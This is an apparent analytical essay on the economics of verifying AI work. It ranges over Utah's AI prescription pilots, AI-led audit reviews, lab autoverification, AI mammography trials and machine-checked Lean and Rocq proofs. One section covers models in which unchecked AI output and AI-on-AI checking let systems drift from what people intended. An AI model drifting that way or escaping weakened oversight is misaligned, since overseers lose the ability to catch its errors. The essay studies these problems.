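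The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes physician checks that become less frequent over time. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The company can move on only if physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has never continued when a rule should have stopped it. Reviews then become weekly, and eventually monthly on a sample of at least 10%. If a patient were severely injured, full physician review would resume.

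In the last stage, most prescriptions may go out without a physician reading them, but each still carries the name and licence of a physician, the "medical prescriber of record". For refills of existing prescriptions, which other companies' systems handle in Utah, the office says that a physician approves each order "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set". Physicians can therefore sign off on the procedure instead of each decision. Utah requires less review as the systems become more capable, but it still requires a person to answer for the result.

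In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the suspension of a prescription refill pilot by the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused, arguing that the pilot was already safe because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That review of every refill is required only in the pilot's first phase. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later raised the requirement for leaving that phase from 250 reviewed prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medicines.

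A few hundred reviews can show that a system is not often wrong, but they can't rule out rare disasters. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* gives the threshold for Legion Health, which refills psychiatric medicines, as more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 refills and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. If physicians reviewed 500 prescriptions and found no dangerous one, the true rate of dangerous prescriptions could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the system is right, since it and the physician can make the same mistake.

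Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, which leaves open whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The pilots are temporary, and the state can end them at any time. They show that one government will reduce human review for narrow, low-risk tasks when a company produces favourable numbers, but it has not yet done so for treatments where a mistake could kill.

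### AI agents that assess auditors

Large organisations often have an internal audit department, whose staff check the organisation's own controls. Professional standards require an independent outsider to assess the department at least every five years. Because this external quality assessment adds another layer of checking above the auditors, it ought to be one of the last tasks done without human judgement.

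In July 2026 the consulting firm Cherry Hill Advisory (2026) launched AI-enabled services for internal auditors. The firm said in its announcement that experienced professionals would interpret the results and that technology was "not a replacement for professional expertise". Five weeks later it was offering external quality assessments by a team "composed primarily of AI agents", as Gaetano (2026) reports in *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs*.

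The sales announcement shows how little a rule about qualifications may protect the work from automation, though it isn't evidence that the assessments are good or that clients want them. The profession's standards require at least one member of the assessment team to be a certified internal auditor, but set no minimum number of human members. One certified person with a dozen agents could meet that requirement. The standards also require the team to be competent and independent, and whoever hires it would have to decide whether agents can be either.

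### Could a firm or an insurer answer instead?

If the purpose of sign-off is to hold someone liable for mistakes, the liable party need not be a person who has read the work. Companies already answer for faulty products that no employee inspected, and US audit reports carry only a firm's signature. In Utah, participating companies must insure themselves against harm from the AI or show that they can cover it, and patients keep their right to sue. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk". According to Drug Topics (2026), the company has acknowledged that both it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility that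 a signing doctor normally has, mostly because the question has not been brought to them.

Whether a firm can be answerable in place of a person depends partly on who is harmed. A patient who has a bad reaction to a cream needs compensation, and an insured company may be better able to pay it than a single doctor. But when shareholders are misled by false accounts, a fine on the company comes out of their own money, while the executives who deceived them may keep their bonuses. That is a good reason for Sarbanes-Oxley to penalize executives personally, and it would still be one no matter how well machines checked the accounts.

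Insurance also works best when mistakes are independent. Suppose 10,000 doctors each write one prescription, with a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful error. An insurer can expect about ten claims, and rarely more than twenty. If one AI system writes all 10,000, the average may be the same, but a single flaw in how it handles one drug could harm hundreds of patients before anyone notices. The insurer would need larger reserves, or would insist that somebody examine a sample often enough to find such a flaw early. Someone could therefore be liable without a human reading every item, but humans would probably still read some of them.

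The physician whose name goes on thousands of unread prescriptions risks her licence. If she can change the protocol, demand a larger sample or stop the system, that risk gives her a reason to use those powers. If the company makes those decisions, she can do little to prevent the errors she answers for. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The federal certifying officers who had to approve more payments than they could examine were in a similar position decades ago, though they could legally refuse.

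## The view that checking is the scarce and costly step

In the earlier example, a job takes eight hours to produce and two to check. If a machine cuts production to six minutes, the whole job takes 2.1 hours instead of ten, and checking rises from 20% of the time to 95%. The job is now about 4.8 times as fast, but speeding up production further can't make it more than five times as fast, because the two hours of checking remain. This explanation of why people still do the checking doesn't depend on a law requiring their signature.

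The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about processors in 1967. If a machine speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor of *N* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times as fast, which can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). Here *p* is 0.8 and *N* is 80. Halving the remaining production time would save three more minutes, while halving checking time would save an hour.

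The law treats the two hours of checking as fixed, but they could grow if a machine's mistakes are harder to spot than a colleague's, or shrink if somebody finds a faster way to check.

### One weak step

Amdahl's law is about time, and *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies similar reasoning to quality. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because the seals called O-rings failed in the cold. In Kremer's model, each task preserves some fraction of the product's value, and the fractions multiply. Ten tasks that each preserve 95% leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If machines then do nine of the tasks perfectly, one extra percentage point of quality in the tenth adds a full point to the product's value, up from 0.63 points before. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) concludes that partial automation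 can raise workers' incomes because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

Better machines make each check less valuable, so checking need not keep gaining value just because it is the last human task. The tasks in Kremer's model build the product, whereas a check repairs it, and repair is worth less when there are fewer errors to fix. If production gets 60 items in 100 right, a checker who catches and fixes 90% of the bad ones saves 36. If production gets 95 right, the same checker saves 4.5. In this example, output would have to grow eightfold before there were as many errors to catch as at the start.

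Kremer's theory helps explain why firms put their best people near the end of production. In one version of the model, workers can discard spoiled work before the next stage, and the most skilled workers handle the later stages, where a mistake ruins more valuable material. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistants' work on the rest was acceptable. However, detecting spoiled work has no cost in this version of the model.

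### Two costs for every task

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) focuses on the cost of noticing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. The paper's model gives every task two costs.

The cost to automate a task is *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*)), where *H* is the task's complexity (roughly how much someone would have to measure to get it right), *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is a firm's private data. This cost falls as computing power and data grow.

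The cost to verify is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is "feedback latency", the time it takes to find out how good the result is, and *S* is the expert's experience. Feedback latency is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment.

Feedback latency is an odd measure of checking because it measures how long someone is responsible for an undetected mistake, not how long they spend looking for it. A reviser might need two hours to check a contract, but if a mistranslation would surface only in a lawsuit five years later, the check counts as very expensive in the model. Much of this "cost to verify" is therefore the cost of carrying risk, which auditors and prescribing doctors also bear. Experience lowers the cost to verify, but it also raises wages, so a check costs 50% more when done by an expert who works twice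 as fast but charges three times as much per hour.

In the model, a firm automates a task if the cost to automate is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for assurance. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, of which 70 are cheap to automate, 60 are affordable to check, and 40 are both. That gives four regimes:

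| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Kinds of task in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | 30 |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | 20 |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | 10 |

The "verifiable share" is the 40% of tasks that machines can do and people can afford to check. The "measurability gap" is the share that is cheap to automate minus the share that is affordable to check, here 70% − 60%, or ten percentage points. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this gap can be misleading, because it shrinks when tasks that only people can do are easy to check. The relevant figure for risk is the 30% in the Runaway Risk Zone. If computing became cheap enough for machines to do everything, and the share people can afford to check stayed at 60%, that zone would grow to 40%.

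### Why firms would use work that nobody has checked

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI work even when they can't afford to check it, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. The authors call the resulting bad output a "Trojan Horse", since it looks like good work until it fails. They calculate its volume as (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*, where *L* is the amount of AI work in use, *s* is the share of it that people can affordably verify, and *τ* is alignment, measured from zero to one as the degree to which AI systems do what people intended. In the example, 30 of the 70 automated kinds of task go unchecked. If the same proportion of 1,000 units of AI work goes unchecked, that is about 430 units, and with alignment at 0.9 about 43 of those are bad.

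How much a firm spends on checking depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. If it expects to pay for none, it spends the minimum on checking. Firms also have a reason to wait for others to check first, because one firm's checking produces tools and precedents that its competitors can use for free.

The same conflict can arise between a firm and its staff. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who each choose how much to delegate and how hard to check. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. She gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, and she is so bad at spotting errors that checking isn't worth the effort. Delegating loses her an average of 1.4 units because the AI fails more often, but it saves her 2.5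 units of effort, so she delegates without checking. Her employer gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so the extra failures lose it an average of 2.6 units, and it recovers only 0.75 from her lighter workload.

She is neither lazy nor overconfident. The benefit of delegating is also proportional to how much she delegates, so she delegates everything or nothing, and a slight improvement in the AI can move her from nothing to everything. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why oversight can fail suddenly.

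Many AI-written code changes have no recorded review, as both models would predict. This doesn't confirm either model, because nobody knows how many of those changes were worth reviewing.

### Fewer juniors and more machine checkers

Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation will make good checkers scarcer. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so if machines do that work, fewer people will have the experience to check it later, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". In the simplified version of their model, experience settles at (*T* + *P*) / *d*, where *T* is the time people spend on routine work, *P* is the time they spend on deliberate practice such as simulations, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. If *d* is 0.1 and there is no practice, cutting *T* from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers experience from 5 to 1, and at the same wage every check costs five times as much.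 Raising *P* to 0.2 would bring experience back up to 3.

Time spent on checking does not appear in this formula, so in the model a reviser who reads machine translations all day and looks up every doubtful term gains no experience. That is a strong assumption, and experiments are needed to test whether people lose the ability to check when they stop producing. The paper cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, that "the ladder is breaking". The employment figure suggests that firms are employing fewer beginners in those occupations, but it does not measure how well the remaining beginners will check.

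Experienced staff's corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them, a related problem that the paper calls the "codifier's curse." The paper acknowledges, though, that well-kept records of failures can also lower the cost of checking.

Catalini and colleagues think firms would gain false confidence if they avoided the shortage by having AI check AI, which gets cheaper as computing power grows, because a producer and checker built in similar ways would miss the same errors. In their model, alignment settles at *T* / (*T* + *ηG*), where *T* is now the human time spent on steering and checking, *G* is the measurability gap and *η* is how fast systems drift from what people intended when nobody corrects them. If *T* is 0.2, *η* is 1 and *G* is 0.1, alignment settles at 0.67. When AI does the checking, they multiply *η* by a penalty for correlated errors. With a penalty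 of ten, alignment drops to 0.17.

The paper specifies only that the penalty is much greater than one, so the size of the drop is assumed. Its direction also depends on an assumption. If AI checkers were good enough to close the gap, *G* would be zero and the penalty, which multiplies it, would have no effect. The pessimistic result follows only if the gap appears to close but actually remains open. Researchers can measure how often two models make the same mistakes.

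### Is checking time "fixed by biology"?

MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". The paper's own formula is less strict because it includes wages, which depend on the market, and feedback latency, which depends partly on what records exist. Biology limits how fast people read and how many hours they can work, but it doesn't determine how much they have to read.

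Checkers spend much of their time finding things, and the producer can do some of that in advance, as in the blueprints that Ma wants authors to attach to scientific papers. Suppose the machine in the ten-hour job spends an extra 0.4 hours linking each claim to its source, and this halves the checking time. Production now takes five times as long, but the whole job takes 1.5 hours instead of 2.1. When production is quick, spending more time on it can shorten the whole job by making checking faster.

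People can also check at fewer points. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row and a person checks only the last result. In one of their three-step examples, a person would take 25 units of time for the first step and 6 for the second, and checking the third step's result takes 4. AI gets the three steps right 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If a person does the first two steps and AI does the third, the expected human time is 35.4 units, including repeated attempts. If AI does all three, it succeeds only about a quarter of the time, so the person checks almost four attempts on average, but the expected human time falls to 15.6 units.

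This works only if checking the final result reveals mistakes made anywhere in the chain. Checking the total on the glove invoice, for instance, would not have revealed the missing boxes. According to the paper, the mechanism still works if longer chains take somewhat longer to check, as long as the extra time is less than the added step would otherwise have taken.

Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions using descriptions of business processes and occupations, combined with data on AI use. They found that people were more likely to use AI for a step when they also used it for the neighbouring steps. This is consistent with people checking a whole chain of steps once, but the data cover only where people use AI, not what they check or how long checking takes.

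### Checking a sample

A firm can check a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If a reviewer fully checks one job in twenty, checking takes an average of 0.1 hours per job instead of two. Production also takes 0.1 hours, so each job takes 0.2 hours in total, and the speed-up is fiftyfold rather than just under fivefold.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take 500 hours, but checking a random sample of 300 would take 15. If the sample contains no errors, the error rate in the whole batch is very probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of being error-free. The same sample would be almost as informative about a batch of a million. Estimating an error rate therefore takes hardly any more work as output grows, which is a serious problem for any theory that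 more production must require more checking.

However, sampling measures errors without removing most of them. If 1% of the 10,000 invoices are wrong, the sample will contain about three of the 100 bad ones, and the company will pay the other 97 unless the result prompts a full check. The sample can also miss a rare problem. If a flaw affects one invoice in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it won't appear. A sensible company would examine the largest invoices individually and sample the rest. If 500 invoices accounted for most of the money, this would take 40 hours.

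Catalini and colleagues regard sampling as inevitable once AI output outgrows the supply of experts, and they treat it as a decline in the share of output that is verified. But in their model a task is either affordable to verify or not, which leaves out partial verification. Sampling can show that a batch's error rate is almost certainly below 1%, and for small invoices that may be all the assurance anyone needs.

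### Buyers who accept errors

Some kinds of unverified AI work are useful, although in the same model such work adds nothing to useful output. People use Google Translate's uncorrected output because a rough translation of a menu is better than none. Kremer notes that clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, so buyers will accept mistakes if the discount is large enough.

Suppose customers will pay $300 for a checked translation and $200 for an unchecked one, and the check costs $120. The translator should sell it unchecked, and checking isn't a bottleneck, because customers will pay only $100 more for it. The outcome is worse if customers can't tell the two kinds apart, because then nobody pays extra for a checked translation, and translators stop checking even for customers who would have paid $150 more. Catalini and colleagues warn that careless work could drive out careful work in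 this way.

Tolerating errors gets more dangerous when accepted work feeds into later work. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse AI systems that search for new knowledge, keep whatever a checker accepts, and train on it. Suppose a checker accepts every true discovery and 1% of false candidates. If 1,000 candidates include 200 new discoveries, it accepts those 200 and about eight mistakes. Later, when the easy discoveries have run out, 1,000 candidates may include only five, and it accepts those five and about ten mistakes. Most of what it adds is then wrong, even though its error rate hasn't changed. In such a process, checking has to improve just to keep the quality of the results steady.

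### What has been measured

The evidence that production has become cheap is much stronger than the evidence that checking is costly. Murray reports that AI systems' accuracy on a well-known coding benchmark rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year, and later systems have passed that level. Catalini and colleagues simply assume the shape of the verification cost curve. They support their warnings with cases such as the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading made prices collapse within minutes, but one failure can't show that checking is getting more expensive relative to production. A direct test would record how long people take each year to check the same kind of item with the same rate of missed errors.

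Even then, the result would depend on what counts as checking. In the paper, a check counts as execution instead of verification once it becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automated test. By that rule, a computer that checks sums is executing, so no automated check could be evidence against the claim that verification stays human.

### Novelty as the bottleneck

Liang (2026) offers a rival account in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, arguing that human effort depends mainly on how much of a task is new to the AI. A task consists of many small decisions. The AI can guess what the person wants for routine decisions, but the person has to specify the novel ones. People also check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. All of this work grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Better AI makes people faster, but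 the effort stays proportional to the size of the task until the AI can do all of it without help. Amdahl's law applies here too, with novelty in place of checking, so if 10% of the work is novel, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

In Liang's simulations, specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort, checking any decision takes 0.05 and correcting an error takes two. If 10% of 1,000 decisions are novel, the person spends about 100 units on specifying, 50 on checking and 230 on correcting. If 30% are novel, specifying rises to 300 and correcting to 490, while checking stays at 50. Checking is the smallest part of the work in both cases, and reducing its effort to zero would save only 13% of the total in the first and 6% in the second. In the ten-hour job, with production at 0.1 hours, reducing checking time to zero would save 95%.

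Liang chose those costs, and says that the simulations don't prove the model. The proportional growth follows from the model's assumptions. One is that the AI doesn't learn during the task. If it did, the person might have to explain less as the work went on. Another is that decisions are largely independent, although a single instruction can often settle many of them. Liang also assumes that a person must inspect a fixed fraction of the output, but accepts that automated tests could keep checking from growing in proportion to output. Inspecting a random sample of fixed size would do the same when an estimate of the error rate is enough.

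Liang supports this with a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Liang argues that the tasks were new to the AI, so explaining and checking took more time than the AI saved. Newer tools are far better than the early-2025 ones used in the trial, and METR's attempt to repeat it was hampered because programmers refused to work without AI. The slowdown would also fit the view that checking alone is the bottleneck. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to record separately how long people spend explaining the task, checking the output and correcting it.

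## The view that easy checks are automated first and only hard ones remain

The hours programmers would record in such a study include only the checking that people still do, not the work of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, which may inspect every line of a project dozens of times a day. According to the last of the four explanations, checking seems to resist automation because of omissions like this. Machines take over easy, exact checks early, people then stop thinking of them as checking, and only the hard checks are left.

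Shopping websites run one of these forgotten checks when a customer types in a card number. The last digit depends on all the others, so the website can detect any single wrong digit at once. Accounting software runs another when it checks that debits equal credits. Few people would call either one verification work.

Suppose a job involves 20 checks, and machines take over one each year, starting with the easiest. Someone who visits after ten years will find people doing the ten checks that machines can't yet do, and may conclude that checking resists automation, even though machines already do the other ten.

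The argument is circular if "hard" only means "not yet automated". Testing it requires a way to identify the easy checks before they are automated.

### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed a "verifier's law" in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. Writing a program that comes with a thorough set of tests meets them far better than translating a contract does.

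| Wei's condition | Meaning | Program with thorough tests | Translated contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since translators disagree |
| Fast | A check takes seconds | Yes | No, a reviser may need hours |
| Scalable | Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with more revisers |
| Low noise | The verdict closely tracks quality | If the tests cover enough | Revisers miss some errors |
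| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank solutions | By the share of tests passed | Roughly |

These conditions matter because AI systems learn partly from scores for their own attempts. A system can learn from millions of attempts if each check takes seconds, but not if each check takes a reviser an afternoon.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have had trouble becoming popular. Benchmark results therefore support the claim that AI solves easily verified tasks, but provide little evidence about how it does on other tasks.

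Wei accepts that some work takes longer to check than to produce. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Computers do both almost instantly, so a machine can take over a check that is no easier than production, as long as the check is exact and takes little computation.

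If Wei is right, the automation of production and the checking left to people may have the same cause. When a check is quick and exact, developers can use it to train a machine to do the production work, and people no longer have to do the check themselves. The trained machine then makes few of the mistakes that such checks can detect, so most of its remaining mistakes are of other kinds. Suppose a batch of AI-written programs contains 40 errors that automated tests would detect and 10 that only a person would notice. Training against the tests cuts the 40 to 2 and leaves the 10 unchanged. The share of errors that people have to find rises from a fifth to five-sixths, although their task hasn't changed.

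Translation fits this account less well. Machines learned to translate largely by imitating human translations, without any automatic test of whether a sentence had kept its meaning. Production could be automated because there were many examples to learn from, and people kept doing the checking for a separate reason.

### Laboratory results that nobody reads

Hospital analysers measure substances such as potassium in blood samples. Traditionally, a specialist checked each result for signs of a clotted sample, a faulty measurement or a mixed-up tube before it went to the doctor. Many laboratories now use autoverification, in which software applies a set of rules and releases any result that breaks none of them.

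*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital that runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software sends a result to a specialist if the analyser raised a warning, if the value is dangerous or outside set limits, or if related results contradict each other. For instance, "direct" bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't exceed the total. A very high potassium level with low calcium suggests contamination with EDTA, a chemical in some collection tubes.

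A "delta check" compares the result with the patient's previous one, if the previous one is less than 90 days old. The software accepts changes of up to *Z* × √2 × √(*CVa*² + *CVw*²), where *CVa* is how much repeated measurements of one sample vary, *CVw* is how much a person's level naturally varies, both in per cent, and *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The √2 accounts for variation in both results. If *CVa* is 2% and *CVw* is 5%, a change of more than about 15% goes to a specialist.

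The software released 71% of results without human review, but only 21% of tubes. Laboratories usually run several tests on one tube, and a tube avoids review only if every result passes. If a tube has four or five tests and each has an independent 71% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is between 18% and 26%. Specialists therefore still had to review about four tubes in five, and the median wait fell by only six minutes for emergency tests and twelve for routine ones.

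At the University of Iowa's hospital, the share of results released automatically rose from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years, as Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014) report in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*. Production came first here too, since the analysers were producing numbers before software could release most of them. But the hospital closed the gap by adding and improving rules, without needing a breakthrough. Part of the difference between the two hospitals is due to policy, because Iowa let its software release most dangerous values while the Turkish hospital held all of them for a specialist.

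The checks left to people at Iowa were not especially hard. Automation rates were lowest for a few uncommon tests, such as the levels of certain drugs, mostly because staff had to dilute those samples and file the results by hand. The most frequently ordered tests had the highest rates. This pattern reflects the amount of work saved at least as much as the difficulty of the checks, because a rule saves more work when it covers more tests.

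Some of the human work moved to checking the rules. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, describe a Chinese laboratory group with 25,487 rules and about 80,000 automatic reports a day. Before the software could release hepatitis B results, staff had to compare its decisions with their own on 3,000 reports, which took 452 hours. A new system cut this to 275 hours, of which people spent 240 reviewing reports. In one evaluation of 833 rules, the laboratory deleted 51 that didn't work, most often because of human error, such as a letter typed in the wrong case.

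It is unclear how often autoverification releases a wrong result. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* acknowledges that the error rate is hard to assess, and infers from nearly two years without reports of obvious mistakes that the system is safe. However, a patient whose result is wrong but looks normal may never know to complain. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial run in which two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that had passed and found no errors. That finding is still compatible with a true error rate of 2%, or about 90 wrong results.

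### The second reader of a mammogram

Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising cancer in an X-ray. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, the second solely to check the first. If tacit knowledge protected checking from automation, it should have protected the second radiologist's job.

Screening programmes keep their mammograms and later learn which women had cancer. A mammogram with a known outcome is the kind of labelled example that a checking program needs. It takes years to find out whether a reading was right, but once the outcome is on file, a computer can instantly score its own reading of that image.

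The largest randomised test so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. For half of them, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. For the other half, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

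*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of AI in diagnosis, reports that in a mammography study, radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group. The saving is close to the most this design allows, because a person still looks at every mammogram. If nine in ten mammograms go to one reader instead of two, 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200.

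Finding more cancers could be misleading if some would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI group therefore met the standard, but the trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths.

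The increase in detection may not carry over to other programmes. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million screenings and found that AI-supported reading detected about as many cancers as two human readers did.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from two London centres to test replacing the second radiologist with a Google AI system. They kept the first radiologist's decision, and when a case needed arbitration, usually because the AI and the radiologist disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision. Replacing the second reader removed about 45,600 readings but added about 1,800 arbitrations, an increase of 53%. People had less work in total, but a larger share of it was disputed cases,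 as the selection argument predicts.

The arbitrators spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer from being called back for tests over a false alarm. But they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later, 80 of whom were diagnosed only after a screening that had seemed clear. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had together flagged 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. The AI had sometimes flagged these women for the wrong reason. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the tumour's position, it had marked the wrong place.

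So the checks left for people may be hard for people too. The selection argument explains why arbitrators receive the difficult cases, but it isn't evidence that they decide those cases well.

People also have to monitor the automated checker. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test in which 12 British sites ran the same Google system on current mammograms without letting it affect anyone's care. The images differed enough from the older ones that the system's threshold for flagging cancer needed resetting. England began a much larger trial in November 2026, which is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

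### From compilers to proof checkers

Compilers do some checking that people have almost entirely stopped doing. Many include a type checker, which rejects a program that tries to multiply a price by a customer's name. Programmers also rarely read the machine instructions a compiler produces. Machines have taken over producing these instructions and nearly all the work of checking them, and no one signs off on each result.

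A type checker can rule out a whole class of mistakes for every possible input, whereas a software test tries only particular inputs. Proof checkers extend this guarantee to almost anything a person can state precisely. Lean, the one AI mathematicians use most, is a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from those axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

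Language models are well suited to writing machine-checked proofs because their mistakes do no damage. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a model invents nonsense, the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model has to try again. Proof checking also meets Wei's first four conditions almost perfectly.

Mathematicians had used proof checkers for decades, but writing a proof in enough detail for a computer was very slow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used computer calculations to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Georges Gonthier produced a fully checked version in 2005, using a proof checker now called Rocq, and it ran to about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

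In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform.

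Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to know that the theorem is proved. It is enough to check that the proof uses no extra axioms and that its final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if Claude had written a strange definition halfway through, the final statement would still follow from the axioms, but a file that long could in principle redefine a symbol and prove something else that looks the same. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a program called a comparator confirmed that the statement matches the one already in Mathlib.

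The comparator automated even the last check, but only because mathematicians had already written down the statement. They also agree on what it means, since it involves nothing more complicated than whole numbers and powers.

New results don't already have a statement in the library. When Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, it worked with an Anthropic employee on a Lean version that passed the comparator. Lean could show that the result was true, but not whether it was interesting. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, also examined the work at the time to understand what the result meant and how it related to earlier research.

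### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The same method works for software. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (shared code that other programs use). All were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by "fuzzing", or feeding programs many unusual inputs to see whether they crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

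Engineers had already written a small test program for each part of a library they wanted to fuzz. The project turned these tests into formal specifications, precise statements of what the code must do. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that Claude then had to prove in Rocq that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

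Each proof covers every input up to the limit, so Dijkstra's complaint that tests can never show the absence of bugs doesn't apply here. The proofs are also about the machine instructions, not the source code, so they would catch a mistake by the compiler.

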